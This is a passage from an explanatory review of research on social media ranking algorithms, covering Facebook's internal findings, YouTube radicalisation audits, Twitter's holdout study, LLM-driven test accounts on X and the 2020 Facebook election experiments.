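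Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts by halving the scores of those its software flagged. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they could still rank first after being halved. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

### Recommendations of groups and pages

Facebook also recommends groups to join and pages to follow, and its researchers had found problems with these recommendations before MSI existed. A 2016 presentation credited to the sociologist Monica Lee dealt with large political groups in Germany. Extremist content was thriving in more than a third of them. According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, the presentation included the sentence "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of this activity came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

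The 64% is a share of joins, and one person can join several groups. The Journal's report does not give the number of joins, the period, or the definition of an extremist group. It also does not specify whether the figure covered groups outside Germany, though other employees told the reporters that the problem extended beyond Germany.

There is also no comparison with ordinary groups. If recommendations led to 64% of joins to gardening groups too, the software was treating extremist groups like any others, which is a different fault from favouring them. Without recommendations, some people would still have found the groups by searching. But the presentation's author, who had access to the records of how people joined, concluded that "Our recommendation systems grow the problem".

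People came to groups through invitations as well as recommendations. In a later internal report, staff found that one follower of QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Donald Trump is secretly fighting a ring of child abusers, had sent over 377,000 group invitations in under five months.

In 2019 a Facebook researcher set up a scripted test account for an invented conservative American woman, "Carol Smith", to record what the software recommended to it. The account first followed a few established pages, including those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump. Within a day the recommended pages had become polarising, and "Page recommendations began to include conspiracy recommendations after only 2 days", according to the study, as quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* quoted another line: "It took less than 1 week to get a QAnon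 recommendation."

Researchers ran two more accounts in the same period. "Karen Jones", a liberal American, began to see memes attacking the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, while an account set up as a user in India received violent images linked to border clashes with Pakistan. All three accounts engaged only with content that Facebook recommended. Most people also look at posts from friends and ignore many suggestions, so the tests show what Facebook can recommend to someone who follows its suggestions unusually closely. With only one account of each kind, they cannot show how many real users were led to similar material. They also could not measure changes in belief, although Vice wrote of how quickly new accounts "can become radicalized".

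A Facebook spokesperson called the Carol study "a perfect example of research the company does to improve our systems" and said it had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon from the platform. A spokeswoman said of the 2016 presentation that the company had since learned a lot and strengthened its policies.

Facebook's answer on MSI was broader. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another executive, Lena Pietsch, added that polarisation had fallen in some countries where Facebook use had risen. These are reasonable objections to the claim that Facebook caused national polarisation, but they do not address the narrower claim in most of the staff memos, that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties had noticed.

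### YouTube's statements about itself

The evidence on YouTube comes mainly from the company's own announcements. YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time instead of clicks in March 2012 and extended the change to search that October, as Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) reported.

YouTube (2012) explained its reasons in a blog post on 6 September. The company counted the time a viewer would spend on the suggested video and on whatever came after it, so a short video could rank well if it led to a long session. YouTube wrote that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how that inference can fail. The company reported that watch time rose immediately, but this showed only that the new ranking met its target.

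In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules ("borderline" content) or that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting false cures or a flat earth. It estimated that these made up less than 1% of the videos on the site. Human evaluators rated a sample, and engineers trained software on those ratings to find the rest. The videos stayed online, and people could still find them by searching or subscribing.

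That December, YouTube said it had made more than 30 changes during the year, and that the time Americans spent watching such videos when recommended from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. Such a large drop suggests that recommendations had been bringing these videos much of their audience. But YouTube did not publish the list of videos or how many hours people had watched beforehand, so outsiders could not check the classification or work out how many hours the 70% represented. The figure also excludes viewing by subscribers, who may have been the most committed viewers.

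### Twitter's long-running holdout

Twitter published its method as well as its results. When it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed as a comparison group, or holdout. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter when they did the study.

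They examined posts from April to August 2020 by national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, using 3,634 accounts. A user counted as having seen a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of posts, the measure was:

Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw at least one of the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who did) − 1

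A result of 0% means equal reach in the ranked and chronological feeds, and 100% means double the reach in the ranked feed. Every major party had a result above 0%. Part of the reason may be that the ranked feed included posts from accounts a user did not follow, while the chronological feed showed such posts only if someone the user followed had reposted them. The differences between parties are therefore more informative than each party's own result.

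In six of the seven countries, Twitter's ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than its left-wing counterpart. In Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals), followed by the UK (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country, which counts against the idea that it favoured extreme politicians.

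When Huszár and colleagues analysed politicians individually rather than by party, they found no significant link between a politician's party and how much that politician was amplified. Both this and the party-level result can be true because the party figure counts each user once, no matter how many of the party's members that user sees.

Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 10% of users on the chronological feed and 20% on the ranked feed, so each has 100% amplification. If they reach the same people on the chronological feed and entirely different people on the ranked feed, their party's reach goes from 10% to 40%, an amplification of 300%. If their audiences never overlap on either feed, the party's reach goes from 20% to 40%, an amplification of 100%. A party can therefore be amplified more than its rival because its members' audiences overlap less on the ranked feed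 than on the chronological one, even when no member is amplified more than a rival politician.

The researchers also studied over 100 million posts linking to American news articles, and the results depended on whose ratings of the outlets they used. With ratings from AllSides, Twitter's ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, amplification was lower for partisan-left and neutral outlets than for the other groups, which had similar levels. The study did not measure whether the articles were true.

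Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a leaked memo, but the comparison was imperfect. Users with the chronological feed still saw posts that users with the ranked feed had shared, and Huszár and colleagues expect this made the measured differences too small. Twitter also used results from the holdout to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed changed over the years partly in response to the experiment.

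The study did not explain why the right did better. The researchers suggest that parties may use Twitter in different ways. Perhaps right-wing politicians wrote posts that drew more replies, or had more active supporters, and a model trained to predict engagement ranked their posts higher as a result. Research Live (2021) reported that Rumman Chowdhury and Luca Belli of Twitter called the cause a "difficult question to answer", because it depends on how users and the software affect each other. Twitter invited outside researchers to examine possible explanations. The holdout compared the whole ranking system with none at all, so to test the explanation about replies, Twitter would have had to remove predicted replies from the formula for a random group of users and see whether the gap between the parties narrowed.

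## What test accounts and viewing records show about YouTube and X

Outside researchers cannot change a company's ranking for a random group of users, as Twitter did with its holdout, so they open test accounts and record the recommendations, or ask volunteers to share their viewing logs. They have used both methods mainly on YouTube, to test the claim that its recommendations lead viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extremist ones.

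In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Others pointed to chains of guest appearances. For example, the podcast host Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. But few people had measured what YouTube recommended. *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2013), a rare early attempt, found that YouTube was very likely to suggest more extreme-right videos to someone who had opened one. This is evidence that YouTube offered more of the same, but it doesn't show whether YouTube drew in people who had started elsewhere.

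### Following commenters and links

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted 349 channels into four groups to look for movement between milder and more extreme channels. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discuss contentious subjects such as race and IQ. "Alt-lite" channels flirted with white nationalist ideas but denied supporting them, while "Alt-right" channels promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. The fourth group contained popular media channels for comparison.

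Viewing histories are private, so the researchers used 72 million public comments. They found people who had commented only on the milder channels and checked where they commented later. In 2017, 777,106 people commented only on Alt-lite channels. The researchers could still trace 352,938 of them in 2018, and 44,017 had by then commented on at least one Alt-right video. That is 12.5% of the people they could trace, or 5.7% of the original group. Among traced people who had commented only on media channels, the figure was about 5%. About 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels.

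Some people did move towards more extreme channels, and they were mostly not there to argue. When Ribeiro and colleagues read 900 comments from the three political groups, only five criticised the video. But comments do not show how people found the videos, which could have been through a recommendation, a search, a link on another site or a guest appearance. The Alt-right channels also published far more videos, 5,843 in 2018 compared with 958 in 2015, so people who already had these tastes had more to watch. The data also exclude people who watched without commenting.

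The researchers studied recommendations separately, collecting more than two million of them between May and July 2019 without logging in. They then simulated a visitor who followed five recommendations in a row at random. A visitor who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed YouTube's channel suggestions came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time. For a visitor who followed video suggestions, the figure was about 0.05%. Even that figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the more than three-quarters of suggestions that led outside the 349 channels.

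YouTube does little to personalise recommendations for a visitor who has not logged in and has no history, so this crawl could not show what it recommended to someone who had spent months watching Alt-lite videos. The crawl also took place after YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos. Ribeiro and colleagues had strong evidence that people moved, but only weak evidence about whether recommendations were the cause.

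### A hundred thousand test accounts

Test accounts can supply the missing history. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 of them. First the researchers needed a political score for each video. They looked up Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those users followed:

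Slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

Each video's slant was scored from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If the people sharing a video followed 90 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, it would score +0.8. The researchers called scores of +0.6 or higher "very right" and scores below −0.6 "very left".

Each test account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political bands ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded the account's homepage, started a video and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion 20 times.

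Training clearly affected the homepage. The first suggestion was a very-right video 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts, and a very-left video 58% of the time for very-left accounts. But the suggestions hardly became more extreme along the trail of recommendations. The average slant went from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones.

These averages could not rise much because they covered only videos from the account's own band, so the average for very-right accounts had to be between +0.6 and +1. The slant score also measures how partisan a video's audience is, so a speech by an ordinary Republican senator could score close to +1 if only Republicans shared it. Two other measures are more revealing. The share of very-right videos that very-right accounts received was 37% higher at the end of the trail than at the start, with no lasting growth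 of this kind on the left. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as "problematic" supplied 1.2% of suggestions at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which their share fell somewhat. Haroon and colleagues think the fall is partly an artefact, because fewer of the channels that appeared late in the trail were on any list.

About 36% of the accounts received at least one suggestion from a problematic channel, ranging from 32% of left and centre accounts to 40% of very-right ones. Very-right accounts received 22,146 such suggestions and centre accounts 16,101. Most of the listed channels lean right, which probably explains part of the difference. The "problematic" label covers QAnon and white nationalist channels, but also socialist ones and the Intellectual Dark Web, so the 2.5% figure does not measure violent or racist extremism.

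YouTube seemed to favour right-leaning videos even for accounts whose viewing did not lean right. On centre accounts' homepages, the first suggestion was a right or very-right video 44% of the time and a centrist one 30% of the time. About thirty accounts that watched a balanced mix of very-left, centrist and very-right videos also got mostly right-leaning suggestions. The audit does not explain why. Right-leaning political videos might be more numerous on YouTube or hold viewers for longer, and a system that predicts watch time would then favour them without being designed to favour a political side.

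Like Facebook's "Carol Smith" account, these accounts followed suggestions far more closely than most people do, so the audit does not show how many viewers follow them that far.

### Building and reversing a misinformation bubble

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, asked whether a viewer who has been watching conspiracy videos can get the recommendations back to normal. In March 2021 their test accounts each watched 40 videos promoting a false theory, then 40 debunking it. The study covered five theories, with ten runs for each. Five of the researchers then rated nearly 3,000 of the videos YouTube had shown, scoring each +1 if it promoted the theory, −1 if it debunked or mocked it, and 0 if it took no side. The table gives the average score of the top ten recommendations.

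| Theory | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 was an inside job | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| Aircraft spread chemicals | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| The earth is flat | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| The moon landing was fake | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

Only the 9/11 and vaccine theories showed a statistically significant rise in the first phase. Videos promoting the 9/11 theory rose from 14% of recommendations to 43%, then fell to 13%. Those promoting the vaccine theory rose from 2% to 13%, then disappeared. The accounts also searched for terms such as "9/11 conspiracy" after every second video, and their search results did not get worse.

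The recovery is harder to interpret than the rise. YouTube shows these recommendations beside the video that is playing, and they depend partly on that video. The account was playing a conspiracy video at both the start and end of the first phase, so any difference came mainly from its viewing history. At the end of the second phase it was playing a debunking video, so some of the improvement may have come from that video and might have vanished if the account had opened a conspiracy video again.

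Tomlein and colleagues also compared their results with a mid-2019 audit of the same theories. They expected to find less misinformation, given YouTube's promises, but there was no significant overall change. Recommendations about the moon landing had improved, but those about vaccines had got worse, with debunking videos down from 29% to 9% and videos promoting the theories up from 1% to 8%. The researchers suspect that new videos were mostly responsible, as the pandemic had produced a flood of material about vaccines. Differences between audits two years apart can therefore reflect changes in the supply of videos as well as in the software that ranks them.

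### What real viewers watched

Records of real people's viewing are less alarming. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used data from a panel run by the research company Nielsen, which logs the web pages its members visit on desktop computers. The data covered more than 21 million video views by 309,813 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019.

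News and politics made up 11% of viewing, most of it from mainstream sources. Far-right videos had a small audience that shrank slightly over four years, although total viewing time rose slightly. "Anti-woke" channels, a category that includes the Intellectual Dark Web, gained viewers and viewing time.

The researchers divided each person's viewing into sessions and found that the videos did not become more extreme, to the left or the right, as a session went on. They should have if YouTube were leading people step by step to extremes. People reached far-right videos by many routes, and recommendations could account for only some of them. Viewers of far-right and anti-woke channels also visited far-right websites, which suggests that they already had these interests when they came to YouTube.

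About a fifth of the videos were no longer available when the researchers looked them up, some because YouTube had removed them for breaking its rules. The researchers estimated the politics of these videos from what the same people watched before and after them. A more basic problem is that the panel recorded what people watched but not what YouTube recommended, so the data don't include extremist suggestions that people ignored.

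*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) draws on data from 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension save the YouTube pages they visited between July and December 2020, including the recommendations. The study separates extremist channels from "alternative" ones, which roughly match the anti-woke group.

| | Alternative | Extremist | Mainstream news |
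|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched at least one video | 15.4% | 6.1% | 43.5% |
| Share of all video views | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Share of views from subscribers to a channel of that type | 92.9% | 84.7% | 61.6% |
| Participants responsible for 80% of views | 1.9% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

Measured by time instead of views, 80% of the extremist viewing came from 0.6% of participants, or about seven people in this sample. With so few people, the exact figure is uncertain, but the audience was clearly tiny and devoted.

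For 851 participants, the researchers also had responses to a 2018 survey measuring hostile sexism and racial resentment. They estimated that someone with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch alternative channels for less than a minute a week, and someone with the highest score for more than six hours, though with a very wide margin of error. Racial resentment was also associated with more viewing, but not after the researchers controlled for hostile sexism. The survey came two years before the viewing data, so what people watched in 2020 cannot have caused their answers. But many of them could have been watching such channels well before 2018, so the survey doesn't show that their resentment came before YouTube.

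Among people who did not subscribe to any alternative or extremist channel, 3% followed a recommendation to one during the study. Chen and colleagues treat this as a minimum. In an audience of 100 million, 3% would be three million people. Recommendations were very different for people already watching extremist videos, where 41% of the suggestions YouTube showed beside the video were for other extremist videos.

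Chen and colleagues treat subscribing to a channel as a sign of demand, but the subscription data do not rule out that YouTube's recommendations introduced people to these channels. A person who subscribed in 2017 after YouTube suggested a channel would look in 2020 like any other willing subscriber. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a report on experiments with YouTube recommendations, makes the same objection.

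### Bots that copy a real viewer

Test accounts show what YouTube recommends but not what a person would otherwise have watched, while viewing logs show what people watched but not what YouTube recommended to them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

1. The researchers took a run of 120 videos that a member of the Nielsen panel had watched between October 2021 and December 2022.
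2. Four logged-in test accounts watched the first 60 in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about each account.
3. One account, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
4. The other three let YouTube choose. The first always played the top suggestion in the sidebar, the second picked at random from the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the homepage.
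5. The researchers compared how partisan the last 60 videos were.

They did this for 125 viewing histories and repeated it for most of them. Ninety-three of the 125 histories came from a cluster of people who watched a lot of far-right news, and 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news. The far-right cluster made up about 1% of the histories in the panel, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two histories from it.

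The accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions generally watched less partisan videos than the control. The difference was small for centrist histories and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. On the study's scale, where a channel counts as far right if it scores above 0.16, every ten additional far-right videos widened the gap by 0.02 to 0.03. The homepage had the most moderate suggestions. The gap did not change as the accounts watched more, so there was no sign of a gradual shift in either direction. A separate test with far-left histories had similar results.

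The study also measured how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's interests change. Some accounts watched 30 videos from a heavy far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar suggestions looked like those of any centrist. Accounts that had first watched 120 far-right videos took no longer. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially for accounts with the longer far-right history, and still contained a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

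Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. The experiment supports this for people who already watch a lot of far-right news. If such a person let YouTube choose their next 60 videos, those videos would probably be milder.

The study is weaker evidence about how people came to watch what they did. The control account replays a person's viewing history, which the study treats as the person's own preference, even though they may have found many of the videos through recommendations. A moderating effect is also easier to find in people who watch the most extreme videos, because almost any other mixture would be milder. For centrists, a single recommendation that introduced someone to an extremist channel would barely change an average over 60 videos.

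The test accounts played each video for half as long as the real person had watched it, up to ten minutes, and got through several months of viewing in two or three days. The researchers say they cannot rule out a different result at normal speed.

### Supply and demand

These results have shifted much of the argument from the recommender to the supply of and demand for extreme videos. On this view, people who already hold extreme opinions look for material that matches them, other people produce it, and YouTube is mainly where the two groups meet. The concentrated audiences, the subscriptions and the visits to far-right websites are all consistent with this view. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' 2024 study cites another consistent finding, that when the right-wing social network Parler shut down, its users found conspiracy content elsewhere and consumed about as much as before.

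Haroon and colleagues accept this framework but object to treating YouTube as a neutral meeting place. YouTube shares advertising money with the people who make videos, which gives them a reason to produce more. The channels that Ribeiro and colleagues studied show how supply can respond to an audience. Four of the five most popular Alt-right channels existed by 2013, but the Alt-right published most of its videos from 2016 onwards. Some channels had begun with other subjects, such as "The Golden One", which first made videos about exercise and computer games.

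Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers behind the 2020 viewing data, makes a similar point in Newswise's *Subscriptions fuel extreme YouTube video views*. He says YouTube may rarely recommend extremist channels to people who don't subscribe to them, but it still hosts their videos for free and steers subscribers towards them. He finds this very worrying.

Both sides can accept most of the measurements, but they disagree about whether demand for these channels exists independently of YouTube. If it does, changing the recommender will achieve little, and removing channels or cutting off their income may only send the audience elsewhere. If years of recommendations helped to create the demand, studies that begin with people's current tastes will miss the most important part of the effect. To settle this, a study would have to follow people from before they had watched any of these channels, and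 none did.

### AI-driven accounts on X

On X, researchers can compare the ranked "For You" feed with the chronological "Following" feed from the same account. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did this with 1,120 test accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. A language model, GPT-4o, controlled each account and played one of 14 invented people, whose age, home, education and politics came from census and survey data. For each post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts browsed each feed four times a day for about ten minutes and saw over 200,000 posts.

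Software labelled each post, using "toxic" for abusive or hateful language and "polarising" for posts that set social or political groups against each other in moral terms. The table gives the share of each kind of post in the chronological feed and how much higher or lower that share was in the ranked feed.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
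|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Not statistically different from zero.

The percentage increases are relative. Toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, or three more in every 200 posts. Polarising posts rose from 14% to about 18.5%, a larger absolute increase.

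The averages combine sharply different results for left and right. All of the increase in toxic posts came from left-leaning accounts. Right-leaning posts gained visibility among both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, so X was not simply showing people more of what they agreed with. Left-leaning posts became less visible to right-leaning accounts and did not gain visibility among left-leaning ones.

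One explanation is that the model, playing a progressive, reacted to right-wing posts its character would dislike, for instance by opening the replies, and X treated this as interest. That would resemble the loop of angry replies that Ziv Epstein described. But the audit cannot test that loop directly because these accounts could not write replies. Replies carried the most weight in X's published formula, so the effect might be stronger for people who do reply in anger.

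X also influenced the baseline, the chronological feed, because each account chose whom to follow from X's own list of suggestions. As with Twitter's holdout, the comparison covers the whole difference between the feeds, not the effect of ranking alone. The accounts were new, and the weeks after a Republican victory were an unusual time for political posts. Morosini and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may not react as people do. Because the same model processed both feeds, its tendencies cannot by themselves create a difference, but they may have affected its size.

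The researchers also varied the age, gender or location that an account presented to X, while the model continued to play the same person. On average, these changes made no reliable difference. They sometimes made a difference for particular invented people, but in opposite directions for different people. Of 252 such comparisons, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce.

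### Why the designs disagree

*Systematic review* covers 23 studies of YouTube's recommendations published between 2013 and 2021. It compares them in words and does not combine their results, because their designs and outcome measures varied too much. The YouTube studies described above also compare different things, so their results cannot be combined either.

| Study | Who chose the videos | Compared with |
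|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | A script that accepted every suggestion | Earlier steps, and accounts with other politics |
| Tomlein and colleagues | A script with a fixed list | The same account before it watched the list |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, viewing panel | Real people | Earlier videos in the same session |
| Chen and colleagues | Real people | Subscribers with non-subscribers |
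| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, copied histories | A real person's history, then a script | What the same person watched next |

Much of the conflict between these findings arises because the studies make different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues found that a very-right test account gets more very-right videos than a centrist one. The study of copied histories found that such an account can also get milder videos than a real far-right viewer would have picked. Whether YouTube "pushes people to the right" depends on which comparison you make.

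Scripts also behave differently from people. A script that accepts 20 suggestions in a row will reach videos that few people would, because people stop, search or go back to a favourite channel. Watching 100 partisan videos for 30 seconds each gives YouTube a much more consistent signal than almost anyone's real viewing. Scripted audits are good for finding out what the software can recommend, but researchers need records of real people's viewing to estimate how often it makes those recommendations.

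Averages can mislead when harm falls on a few people. Suppose recommendations make 990 viewers slightly more moderate, by 0.01 on some scale, and move another ten by 0.5 towards extremism. The average change is about −0.005, which looks like a small benefit. A study would have to recruit many people to include even a few like those ten, and people with extreme views may be less willing to install a researcher's browser extension. The copied histories partly solved this by deliberately including heavy far-right viewers, but those people already watched such content heavily, while the ten in this example are still moving towards extremism.

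The largest gap in the evidence is the period before 2019. Tufekci was writing about YouTube as it was in 2018, but nearly all the detailed records of its recommendations date from after the changes of January 2019. For earlier years, researchers have comments and the Nielsen viewing logs, neither of which shows what YouTube recommended. The logs are still evidence against a strong version of the claim, since people's viewing did not become more extreme within sessions even then. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that testing the old system would require recreating YouTube as it was, which they believe is impossible. Chen and colleagues add that the people most open to extreme videos may already have been radicalised before 2019, in which case a study that began in 2020 would have recorded them as loyal subscribers.

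## Experiments and comparisons on platforms' own feeds

Researchers have studied real users' own feeds because test accounts have no opinions to change and viewing logs don't record what the same person would have seen under a different ranking. Some collect a person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment and compare the posts, which shows what the ranking adds to that person's choices about whom to follow. Others randomly assign people to use one feed for weeks and then survey them, which can show whether the ranking changes what people think.

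### Posts that get reactions and posts people want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter. For political posts, they also rated how partisan the post was, whether it was hostile to the other political side, and how it made them feel about each side.

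The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of chronological posts typically varied.

| Rating | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
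| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

Anger increased most, about twice as much as sadness or anxiety. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and calmer, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 rated the posts' emotions and politics instead.

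The last two rows bear most directly on engagement as a proxy for what users want. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking worked by the company's own measure. Yet users liked its political posts less than those they would have seen in a chronological list. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this kind of gap between engagement and preference.

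The differences are moderate and come from comparing ten posts per feed at one moment. The participants came from a website for paid online tasks and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They also stopped to judge each post, which few people do while scrolling, so their answers may overstate how much a normal visit affects someone's feelings.

### A feed built from users' own answers

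If ranking by reactions causes the trouble, platforms could instead rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the posts they had already collected. They scored a post 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they did not want more. They then made a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from readers filtering out attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers saw fewer posts from political opponents. Compared with the ranked feed, the new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

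The researchers partly solved this by breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They tested it on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents that readers would have welcomed. On the other hand, the simulation used each person's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict from a small number of surveys.

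### Promoted posts and personal values

A person may want to see a post without approving of what it stands for. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared feeds with people's broader values. Ziv Epstein's account of angry replies leading to more provocative posts is based on this study.

The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, from a standard psychological scheme. A language model trained on human ratings identified the values that posts expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from an account the participant followed more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

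The study used a rank correlation to compare how much a person cares about different values with how much the feed promotes them. The correlation is +1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The accounts people followed mostly posted in line with their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the ranking promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with theirs. The ranking favoured posts about obeying rules, keeping society secure and preserving tradition, and it held back posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone's welfare. Someone who puts caring first and tradition last would therefore get a feed tilted away from their priorities. The tilt is weak, but on average both Democrats and Republicans misjudged its direction, thinking the feed promoted posts that fitted their values.

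The mismatch was larger for Democrats. The table shows it by party, along with what people did with posts in the 24 hours after joining the study.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the feed promoted, repeat study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
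| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but their replies had little connection with their values. X gives predicted replies a large weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they object to and that the system then shows them more such posts.

There is little evidence about replies. The researchers could match only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people to posts with value ratings. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so there were probably about 65, divided between the parties. Replies are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Morosini and colleagues' audit found a similar gap between left and right with test accounts that could not reply. Epstein and colleagues point to a second possible cause, which is that the posts with the most engagement across X tended to express values closer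 to Republicans' own. They say an experiment is still needed to test the proposed loop.

### Three experiments on Facebook during an election

The largest experiments on whether feeds change opinions took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta's researchers worked with 17 academics. The company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not block the results, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Meta paid for recruitment and data collection but did not pay the academics.

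Between late September and late December, the researchers changed the feeds of consenting users and compared these users with others who kept the standard feed. The table gives the main results for Facebook, where each experiment had about 23,000 participants.

| Change | What people saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 15% more political content, 69% more from untrustworthy sources, 43% less uncivil content | No significant change |
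| No reshared posts | Less than half as much political news, 31% less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Like-minded sources supplied 36% of views instead of 54% | No significant change |

The first experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), also included about 21,000 Instagram users. Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the standard feed. The chronological group spent 37% more time there than the average American user, and the standard group spent 73% more.

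In the chronological feed, which critics often present as the safe alternative, content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, while uncivil posts fell from 3.2% to about 1.8%. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that untrustworthy content increased because Facebook's standard ranking moves posts down if their source repeatedly shares misinformation, and a chronological feed has no such rule. Switching to a chronological feed therefore removes this protection along with the incentive to provoke.

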